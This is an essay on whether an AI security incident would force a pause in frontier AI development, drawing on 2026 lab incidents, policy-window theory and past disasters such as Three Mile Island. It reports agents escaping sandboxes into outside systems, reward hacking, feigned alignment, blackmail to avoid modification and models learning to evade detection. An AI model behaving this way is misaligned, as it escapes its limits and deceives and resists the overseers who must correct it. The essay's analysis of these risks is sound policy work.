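# Would a serious AI security incident force a pause in frontier AI development?

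## Security incidents, pauses and what it means to force one

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies do most of it, and people who follow the field disagree about what, if anything, would make them pause. Some predict that only a large and visible security breach would, such as the theft of a leading model. They expect companies to respond to smaller incidents with repairs and promises, but to keep training models because their competitors do. Others think that several small incidents could together force a pause.

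Both camps can cite what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It did so even though nobody had stolen a model, but the pause covered only part of one company's training, and smaller runs continued. Whether this counts as an incident forcing a pause depends on how one defines "incident", "forcing" and "pause".

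### Models, weights and training

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, uses a British government definition of frontier systems as general-purpose ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it now, so a halt to "frontier" work applies to whichever models are most advanced when the halt begins.

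Training a model gives the developer a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge, and can retrain it to answer requests the developer trained it to refuse.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the developer starts from random weights and adjusts them over weeks or months until the model gets good at predicting an enormous body of data, mostly text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Many of these tasks involve tools, so the model may run code or open network connections during training. For this reason, OpenAI's *Pacing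 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts frontier RL runs and the company's internal use of its models among the highest-risk work. RL also has a known failure called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Running a finished model is called inference, and a developer can do a great deal of it in-house before any customer sees the model.

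### Three kinds of incident

"Security incident" is a loose term for at least three different things, and they call for different remedies.

A developer can lose its model weights or training methods to a thief, a spy or a careless employee. It cannot recall a copied file, so the natural response is tighter security to protect what has not yet been taken. The argument for pausing training is indirect. If someone has just stolen one model, it makes little sense to build a stronger one in the same place. A company can delay training for this reason even if nothing has been stolen. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that when Anthropic put off its next pretraining run in November 2026, it was also setting up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal.

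An AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools to pursue a task with little supervision, can get into systems that its operators never gave it access to. This happened in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also reviewed its own records and found that several of its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. In such incidents the training and testing are themselves the hazard, so halting the run removes the danger directly, provided no copy of the agent is active elsewhere. The halt then lasts until better isolation and monitoring are built.

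Outsiders can also misuse a released model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five remedies, from lightest to most severe: the developer can block particular users, limit how often anyone may use the model, filter its outputs or remove features, forbid certain applications, or shut the model down. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, political operatives use a company's agents to destabilise the government of a small country. The company brings back an hourly limit on prompts, with exemptions for customers such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later, without stopping any training. All five remedies require the developer to control access to the model, so the paper's framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

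An incident can belong to more than one of these categories. If someone steals a model and runs it, the incident is both theft and misuse, and the developer can no longer block the user or filter the output. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, that would also be theft, even though no human stole them.

Legislators have had trouble with the same boundaries. When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act, its law on frontier models, a "safety incident" could be a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of weights, the critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use. The event also had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but nobody had to be hurt. The final version, in force from 1 January 2027, counts the theft of weights only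 if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's SB 53 sets the same condition for both stolen weights and loss of control of a model, and gives large developers 15 days to report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). So if a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model, the clause on weights would not require a report until somebody was physically harmed.

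Ortega would set a much lower threshold for what counts as an incident. He proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model, explaining why it poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the case, including a near miss, would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency. The agency could then coordinate containment and require better security from every relevant developer. Incidents would be common under this definition, and most would be unlikely to force a pause.

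### Four questions about a pause

A pause is a temporary stop to some stated part of frontier development. It is defined by who stops, what they stop, how long the pause lasts and what ends it, though headlines usually give only the length.

In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI, acting alone, suspended RL training and internal inference of its frontier models, its second pause of the year. It set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and restarted on 1 October after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. The pause ended when OpenAI judged its own repairs good enough. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security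 risks* reports that the company decided to keep frontier training off the internet until it has adequate safeguards.

A pause can end on a fixed date, when someone meets a condition, or when an authority gives permission. A fixed date is predictable, but it may arrive with nothing fixed. A condition ties the restart to the problem, but much then depends on who decides whether it has been met. Anthropic combined a date and a condition in November. It moved the start of pretraining to January and said it might wait longer if its progress by then was unsatisfactory, Business Today reported. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime.

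The smallest pause is one company holding back one training run. OpenAI did this in August with its largest planned RL run, while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards. A company can also stop all its frontier training, or a government could order a stop. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Frontier Act, a bill from US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would allow the government to suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order might apply to only one company's model and leave its rivals free to continue. A general pause binds all the leading developers in one or several countries, by agreement or by law.

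The most far-reaching kind of pause is a binding international halt. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for moving in that direction in stages. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. Development would resume only if those failed and China was set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

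### Delayed releases, slowdowns and bans

Several other measures can look like pauses to outsiders. A delayed release keeps a model from customers, but the developer may go on training it and using it in-house. A delay would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing and involved an unreleased model. A single announcement can also combine different measures. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would delay the release of its next model to expand testing, slow the model's development, and pause only those internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements.

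In a slowdown, unlike a pause, work continues at a lower speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies heavily on this distinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are large, and that safe development is possible. But he does want companies to slow down. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he promised that under such a policy "progress will still seem fast". One of his proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors.

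A pause in pretraining can slow AI progress less than a waiting period on the use of new models. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period. If that applied to each new model throughout the coming acceleration, he estimates, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates come from his group's own model and carry wide uncertainty. The pretraining delay has less effect because researchers and existing models can continue running experiments, whereas a waiting period limits the use of each new model in the research itself.

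A permanent ban has no planned end. A pause is also a ban in practice if it can end only on a condition that nobody knows how to meet.

### When an incident "forces" a pause

An incident forces a pause if, without the incident, the pause would not have happened or would not have happened when it did. This counterfactual test is often hard to apply, as three invented cases show.

Suppose a company's agent breaks out of an RL run and the company stops that run the same afternoon. The run was on schedule and nobody had planned to interrupt it, so the incident clearly forced the pause. But such a tiny pause is little evidence of whether the industry would ever stop.

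Suppose a company has already decided to delay its next model by six weeks to rebuild its security. A rival then suffers a breach, and the following week the company announces the delay and mentions the breach. The breach gave the company an occasion to announce the delay but didn't force it, because the delay would have happened anyway. If the company extended the delay from six weeks to ten because of the breach, then the breach forced the extra four weeks.

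In the last case a legislature votes for a halt two years after a breach. The preamble cites the breach, and also unemployment and a run of alarming test results. A plain yes or no is out of reach here, though one can still reason about the odds. Say that such a law had a 10% chance of passing without the breach and a 30% chance with it. If the breach could only help the law's prospects, then a third of the worlds in which the law passes would have had it regardless, and the breach made the difference in the other two-thirds:

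(0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30 ≈ 0.67

The percentages are made up, and nobody has reliable ones. The calculation still shows that a breach can be the probable cause of a law that passes, even if the law was unlikely to pass after the breach.

Real pauses are harder to classify than the first two cases. OpenAI gave two separate reasons for its August measures: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, already required safeguards during development at that level, whether or not the company planned a release. OpenAI also said that Astra had no part in the July attack. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI halted inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, and the incident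 plainly forced that step. The holds on Astra work might well have followed from the capability finding alone. The two-week stop in RL training falls somewhere in between, because OpenAI cited both developments and did not say what it would have done in response to either one alone.

A company's own account does not settle whether an incident forced a pause either. Amodei described Anthropic's November delay as proactive and not the result of an incident, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That may be accurate about the immediate reason, but it leaves open whether Anthropic would have accepted a six-week delay in the middle of a race if there had been no incidents that summer.

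The answer therefore depends on the kind of pause. Incidents have already forced a company pause. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a single agent reached an outside chatbot. The prediction that only a huge breach would force a pause is therefore false for company pauses, but it could still prove right for a general pause. On 1 December 2026, Lifland was still arguing for a general pause, against the declared view of the head of a leading developer.

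## The argument that only a large, visible breach would bring a pause

People who expect a general pause only after a large breach are making a claim about politics as much as about AI. Their argument has five premises:

1. The dangers that would justify a pause are too abstract to move the people who could order one.
2. Governments make costly changes of policy mainly in policy windows, short periods in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide.
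3. Developers and officials absorb small incidents. They respond with repairs, explanations and promises, development continues, and no window opens.
4. A large, visible breach that people could clearly attribute to AI would open a window.
5. Governments would use that window to pause frontier development.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes nearly the whole argument. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that makes a larger future risk credible. According to the essay, a pause is one of several measures that "may become discussable only after a concrete incident reframes the risk". Governments are better at reacting to problems than at anticipating them, and after a warning shot advocates can ask them to respond to a failure that has already happened.

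The dangers of frontier AI sound abstract. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four: loss of control over powerful AI systems, misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers, and permanent authoritarian rule. None of these has a date or a list of victims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control calls it "a diffuse, abstract risk". The think tank hopes to turn that risk into graded warning levels so that officials know when to step in.

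Appeals made without an incident also have a poor record. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to "pause giant AI experiments". Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and their companies kept training larger models. This counts against the first premise, because these executives could have stopped at least their own companies and took the danger seriously enough to sign. Something other than the abstractness of the danger must have held them back.

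### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a policy window in a theory he published in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He built on an earlier "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine unpredictably.

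Kingdon described three streams that run through government side by side. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials think need action, which they learn about through statistics, feedback on existing programmes and sometimes a disaster. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists may have drafted years before anyone in power wanted them. The politics stream contains the balance of parties, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. A window for policy change opens when someone can join all three, and it soon closes. For a pause, officials would have to accept that some AI danger is real, somebody would need a workable plan for a halt, and political leaders would have to believe they could politically survive ordering one.

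Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for the push that a problem often needs before it gets attention. He applied it loosely to disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and defined the term more narrowly. Under his definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland added "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

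The theft of a leading model would fit most of this definition. It might not fit the last part, because a company or an intelligence agency could know about a theft for weeks before the public did.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Turning that attention into law is much harder. Birkland (2019), in the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, revises some of his earlier views and warns that an event does not guarantee any change. Supporters of change have to act while people are alarmed, whereas opponents can wait for attention to fade and the drawbacks of bold action to become clearer.

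There is good support for the idea that costly changes tend to need a window. In Kingdon's theory, though, a window can also be opened by a worsening statistic or by a shift in political mood unrelated to any disaster. If unemployment rose sharply and voters blamed AI, a window for a pause might open without any breach. The five premises don't rule this out. Even if all of them are true, they show only that a large breach would bring a pause and that small incidents would not.

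### How developers and governments absorb small incidents

Many small incidents never require anyone in government to make a decision. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require a report only after an incident has done harm, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). The developer often can't know about that harm. For example, it may notice that someone has copied its weights but never learn what the thief did with them.

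*The Law of Stop* (2026) examines roughly 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, and asks what stopped the system in each. In a large majority, nothing did. More often than not, this was because nobody had the means or the authority to stop the system, rather than because someone who could stop it chose not to. Where a stop was possible but nobody had provided for one, the missing provision was more often legal or institutional than technical. These figures are only loosely relevant to frontier development, because few of the cases involved AI agents and switching off a product is a much smaller step than pausing research. Still, they suggest that incidents can be absorbed without anyone deciding that they should be, because nobody has the job of stopping anything.

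When a developer does act, it usually repairs the fault and resumes, as OpenAI did in September. These repairs are worth making, but they also leave critics with little to demand, because the fault everyone was worried about is gone.

Some critics think the repairs fix less than they appear to. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they contrast AI developers with air-crash investigators, who trace each accident to its cause. They argue that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, and that nobody finds out what went wrong inside the model because nobody designed its inner workings. Their argument applies better to a model's behaviour than to the environment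 around it. A developer can fully understand a badly configured network and fix it permanently, even if it has no idea why the model looked for a way out.

That difference also makes it tempting to blame an incident on a misconfiguration. OpenAI traced the September escape to a configuration error, which may be accurate, but this explanation draws attention away from the model that exploited the error. DeLeo and colleagues describe how officials in other fields similarly present an event as unforeseeable to shift the blame from human failings to chance. An industry can even claim an accident as a success. Birkland notes that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, supporters of nuclear power argued that the plant's layers of protection had worked.

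People become less alarmed as incidents repeat. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, another essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some people take a near miss as a sign that disaster was close, while others conclude that the danger was exaggerated because nothing terrible happened, and take more risks. It compares the second group to people who are reassured by the near misses of the Cold War because none ended in a nuclear attack. Early misbehaviour by AI is especially easy to dismiss, since a weak system's attempt to escape tends to look clumsy or even funny. Soares and Yudkowsky expect the next, slightly better attempt to get no coverage because it resembles the last one. Birkland suggests that disasters in general may stop focusing attention once they become frequent.

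*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they may no longer hear the same warning. An incident that alarms one group may barely reach another, or may reach it as a story about the first group's overreaction.

Finally, governments and companies can treat an incident as a reason to strengthen defences. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from public release because it could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The British government's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos was better at cyberattack than any other model it had tested. According to an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia, the government's response was a blog post and advice to businesses to improve their cybersecurity and sign up for an early warning service. In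 2025, after attackers used its programming agent to carry out most of a hacking campaign, Anthropic said that the abilities they had exploited also made its models crucial for defence. There is some truth in this, and anyone who proposes a pause can therefore be accused of weakening defences.

### Whether small incidents add up

According to the accumulation view, small incidents do have some lasting effect. Kingdon himself thought that events close together could have a combined effect, because one may look like a fluke but two look like a trend. Birkland gives the example of the anthrax letters that came a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The connection between the two was unclear, but each made the other more frightening.

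There is some statistical evidence for this. *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change* (O'Donovan 2017) examined which American states adopted policies to buy out flood-prone land and measured the focusing events of the preceding ten years. The results supported the older theory that a focusing event can trigger a policy change and suggested, more tentatively, that the combined events of the three years before a change helped to trigger it. DeLeo and colleagues cite the paper for a stronger claim, that accumulated experience tends to create opportunities for policy change and single events tend not to, but O'Donovan's own summary gives weight to both single events and accumulated experience.

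DeLeo and colleagues also think sudden events and slow build-ups are less distinct than Birkland's definition implies. Officials usually learn of disease outbreaks through a series of rising numbers. But when the numbers rise fast enough, as they did with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, they affect the political agenda much as a single shock would. By the same reasoning, a dozen minor AI escapes in one summer could have the same effect as one large breach.

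Companies also find it harder to excuse repeated incidents. A company can blame one escape on a badly configured network, but after the third, people will start asking why its models keep looking for errors to exploit. After each incident, legislators draft bills that can be revived later if they fail, journalists and officials learn more about the subject, and companies write commitments that others can hold them to. OpenAI probably would not have suspended its frontier RL training in September over one agent's limited internet access if the attack on Hugging Face had not come first.

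*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, proposes a weekly council at which American intelligence officials and technical leaders from the AI labs would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities together. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signals was, and what the government should do if it were true. The council would make it harder to absorb incidents one at a time, because someone would have the job of connecting them.

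However, the evidence for accumulation comes from modest policies. Buying out some flood-prone houses costs a state far less than a halt would cost the AI industry, on which investors have staked hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody has shown that small events can add up to a change as large as a halt. Accumulation and habituation also predict opposite results from the same series of incidents, so a supporter of either can explain almost any outcome afterwards.

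Whether a series of small incidents opens a policy window probably depends on whether they get worse and how close together they come. Birkland observes that in a field where accidents are common, another one adds little information unless something about it is new. A tenth escape like the previous nine would be routine, but one that did more damage than any before it, a month after the last, could alarm people who had ignored the others. The claim that small incidents open no window is therefore fairly safe for repeats of the same minor failure but doubtful for a series that escalates.

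The two views can both be partly right. A string of small incidents might make a medium-sized breach enough to bring a pause, and the public would then remember the breach as the cause.

### What a breach would need to open a window

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that says it aims to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In 2026 its researchers set out eight criteria for a warning shot that would lead to effective action, and applied them to pandemics, several military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

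| Criterion | What it requires | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible on what we know now | Attackers have already hit power grids and a pipeline without AI, and AI agents make such attacks easier |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to act | Present agents can already carry out most of a hacking operation |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | A fairly easy pass, if the attack interrupts a service people depend on |
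| Sudden | Its effects arrive over a short period, so that people share a moment of alarm | Uncertain, since attacks may get worse by degrees |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them rethink | Difficult, because experts and films have warned of it for years |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it, whether or not it did | Fairly likely, since autonomous agents often leave signs of their speed |
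| Backlash | It creates hostility to further AI development | Doubtful, because people are likely to want AI for defence |
| Response available | Advocates have a developed, legitimate policy ready | Left out of the grading, as it depends on preparation and not on the event |

Two past attacks show why visible disruption matters. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. The operation was technically impressive but drew little lasting attention outside the security community. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They did not tamper with the pipeline's controls, but the operator shut it down, drivers queued to panic-buy petrol, and the White House became involved. Although the Colonial attack did no physical damage, it is probably the cyberattack that Americans have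 felt most.

This comparison is discouraging for anyone hoping that a breach at an AI company will bring a pause. The prediction requires a breach that is both large and visible, but a breach can be only one of these. A thief who copied a leading model, for example, would not disrupt anyone's daily life.

MIRI's researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. A list of eight conditions makes that conclusion easier to reach, because the chance of meeting all of them falls quickly. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight about one time in six:

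0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

But the chances of meeting each criterion are not independent. An attack that leaves a city without water is likely to be both sudden and visceral. Not every criterion is strictly necessary, either. MIRI's researchers accept that society might wake up without a sudden event, though they think this is much harder. The list is more useful for finding the weak point of a particular scenario than for calculating how likely any response is.

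Research on climate disasters gives another reason to doubt that a large shock is enough. *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) notes that disasters make voters more worried about the climate but often have little or no measurable effect on policies to reduce emissions. Part of its explanation is that rebuilding and crisis management use up the money and attention that prevention would need. This obstacle would be smaller after a theft of model weights, which destroys nothing, and much larger after a cyberattack that shut down hospitals or a power grid. The incidents most likely to alarm the public may therefore also leave governments least able to organise a halt.

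How much a disaster would change minds is also uncertain. The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people who disagreed about AI risk what would alter their views. Sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. When told to suppose that a series of escalating AI disasters had killed 100,000 people or done more than $10 billion of damage, they raised it only to 0.25%. They may have been stubborn, or they may have expected such disasters to provoke a strong public reaction that would make the final catastrophe less likely. The second explanation would support the idea that a large incident would create an opportunity for a pause.

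### Whether governments would choose a pause

When a crisis creates an opportunity for new laws, legislators turn to proposals that are already available. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act soon after the attacks of September 2001, and Birkland points out that the political right had wanted most of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004. Legislators also prefer measures they already have the power to take. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, and Congress settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters simply send more money to existing programmes.

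Because of this lesson, advocates of a pause are trying to have a plan ready before a breach happens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI applications. The Frontier Act, also in draft, includes a power to suspend dangerous models.

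Governments also have less demanding options, which often fit the incident better. If someone steals a model's weights, the obvious response is a law requiring stronger security at AI companies. If criminals use a model to attack a water company, legislators can limit access to the model or pay for better defences. An industry-wide halt to training would address neither problem as directly. It would also demand far more of governments, which would have to agree on what to stop, find ways to check that others had stopped, and probably negotiate with foreign rivals through more than one failed round. This could take several times longer than a policy window stays open.

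For these reasons, the claim that governments would choose a pause is the weakest of the five. A breach would be a more persuasive reason to pause if it showed that training itself was dangerous. If an agent in training copied its own weights to outside computers and kept working there, for instance, better security would be a less convincing response.

### Reasons to think no incident would be enough

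Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a large breach would create an opportunity to act, or that governments would use it well. They say the warnings have already started, and cite models that cheated on programming tasks, pretended to share their developers' values and, in laboratory tests, tried blackmail to avoid being modified. Fifteen years ago, they recall, people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape, but the response when it happened was "a collective shrug".

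They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from any survivable disaster. In their view, an AI capable of overpowering humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. A visible disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and companies could blame bad users or a model too stupid to recognise a trick. Either explanation would be an argument for building better AI. They cite COVID-19 as a precedent. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but that possibility did not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

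However, they concede that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were already prepared to push for one. They compare this with the American officials who used the attacks of 2001 to justify an invasion of Iraq they already wanted. So they expect an incident to fail only if this preparation is missing, which is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts for any policy.

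The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less dismissive of warning shots but thinks it would be overoptimistic to rely on them. He uses the term for cases where people catch a fairly weak AI system seeking power it should not have, for example by breaking out of a contained environment. He thinks such cases should worry people a great deal, and that it is better to have them early. But people may recognise a problem without solving it, or fix it only superficially. For example, if a developer penalises a model every time it catches the model lying, the model may learn to tell only lies the developer cannot detect.

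Carlsmith also expects warning shots to become rarer as models improve, whether or not developers have made them safer, because a more capable model can better predict which attempts people will notice and prevent. OpenAI's incidents of summer 2026 count as warning shots in his sense, because agents broke out and the company discovered it. If a later year passed without such incidents, outsiders could not tell whether developers had fixed the problem or the models had become good enough to avoid detection.

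His last reason is that some developers would carry on even if everyone knew about the problem. They may think the risk is lower than others do, or accept it for profit or a lead over competitors, and their progress then puts pressure on more cautious developers. He points to climate change, where decades of clear warnings have not solved the problem. Carlsmith still thinks people's efforts to correct misbehaving systems may well avert catastrophe. But if he is right about rarer warnings, the large and visible breach that the fourth premise requires might never come, or might come after AI systems had become too capable to stop.

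### Reasons to think an incident could speed development up

Some who accept that a breach would give governments an opportunity to act expect them to speed up AI development rather than pause it. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Americans took it as a warning and expanded their own space programme.

MIRI's researchers see the same danger in several of the scenarios they examined. A pandemic made with AI's help could become an argument for developing medical AI faster, and people might never learn of AI's role, since the pathogen might show no sign of it. Military software that let one drone defeat ten others would alarm generals, and many would want it for their own forces. Governments that had fallen behind might favour restraint, but those in the lead would have less reason to.

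*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a related result with a mathematical model of two competitors racing to build AI that matches human abilities. In the model, disasters short of extinction don't slow the race, because the winner still takes the whole prize and the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision. This result implies that governments would not choose to pause after a breach, even one that badly frightened them.

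### Reasons to think no incident is needed

MIRI has campaigned for a worldwide shutdown since 2024 without waiting for a disaster. Soares and Yudkowsky think something other than a disaster might turn the public against AI, such as a technical advance that leads models to act on their own initiative. This view contradicts the argument's first premise, that the dangers are too abstract to move anyone before an incident.

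Company rules and decisions give some support to the view that a pause would not require a breach. Under OpenAI's rules, a test result can show that a model may have reached the "Critical" threshold without anyone suffering an attack. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic's six-week delay in November did not require an incident either. Test results are indicators in Kingdon's sense, and they can be specific enough to act on even when the danger is still in the future.

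However, a company can make such a decision in an afternoon, and its executives understand the tests. A general pause needs agreement from rival companies, or from legislators who do not work with these systems and whose voters may never have heard of the tests. So far, evidence of danger has led individual companies to pause without a catastrophe, but it has not led to a general pause.

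## What disasters and near misses in other fields led to

If large, visible events cause halts, the worst disasters in other fields should have stopped the most activity for the longest time. The table lists eight events, roughly in order of the harm they caused.

| Event | Direct harm | What stopped | How soon | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | None | Nothing | – | – |
| Letter on recombinant DNA, 1974 | None | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | At once | About 7 months |
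| US laboratory lapses, 2014 | No known illness | Federal funding for some virus experiments | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No detectable health effects | Some similar reactors, and licences for new ones | Weeks to months | Months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Few if any radiation deaths, over 100,000 people evacuated | Reactors in Japan and Germany | 4 days in Germany, 14 months for all of Japan | Years, or for good |
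| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 346 deaths | One type of airliner | 1 day after the second crash | 20 months in the US |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, perhaps thousands later | Italy's reactors, but nothing internationally | Over a year | For good |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Millions of deaths | Travel, schools and much business | Weeks | Months at a time |

The amount of harm an event caused is a poor predictor of whether work stopped afterward. Scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 after a published letter warned of possible hazards, but the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion did not lead to an international halt in nuclear power.

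### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. About two million people nearby received an average of 1 millirem of extra radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.

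About two weeks later, an NRC spokesman said the agency was not considering shutting any plants, The Harvard Crimson reported. It soon did shut some, and the obvious candidates were reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, which had also built the damaged one. TIME's *Nixing Nukes* describes a debate in which some critics wanted every nuclear plant in the country closed, while others pointed to the plants' safety records and the electricity people would need that summer. Rancho Seco, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in California, had to make a set of short-term changes, and on 27 June the NRC told its owner that it could restart, according to an NRC summary (2024).

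The NRC also stopped granting operating licences to new plants, the closest thing in the nuclear record to a general pause. The halt covered the whole American industry and lasted while the agency revised its rules, but existing plants kept running. President Carter endorsed it in December 1979 but urged the agency to finish within six months, because the country needed new plants to reduce its dependence on foreign oil. In a letter to a member of the public, the NRC (1980) quoted his statement and added that it had approved a first licence, for fuel loading and low-power tests, on 28 February. According to an official NRC history, the agency issued the first full-power licence in August 1980 and more than 40 others over the next nine years.

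The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island forced a pause in licensing, but it was only one cause of the long decline in American nuclear construction that people often blame on it. Utilities had placed no new orders since 1978, the year before the accident. Rhode Island and California had restricted new plants in 1974 and 1976, and the main reason for such restrictions was that the country had nowhere permanent to put nuclear waste, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). *Nuclear Power in the USA*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, attributes the lack of construction starts between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas and years of construction delays, though it also calls the accident a major setback.

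The accident changed public opinion. For the first time, one survey found more people opposed to building new reactors than in favor, although polls also showed that the public did not want to close existing ones. The government used this shift to introduce a short halt and a long list of safety reforms. An event can therefore make policy change possible without hurting anyone, if it is frightening enough.

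### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The radiation from Three Mile Island stayed in the United States. Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants but saw no need for a treaty. On 26 April 1986 a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test for which its operators had turned off the safety systems. Fallout spread across Europe, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later.

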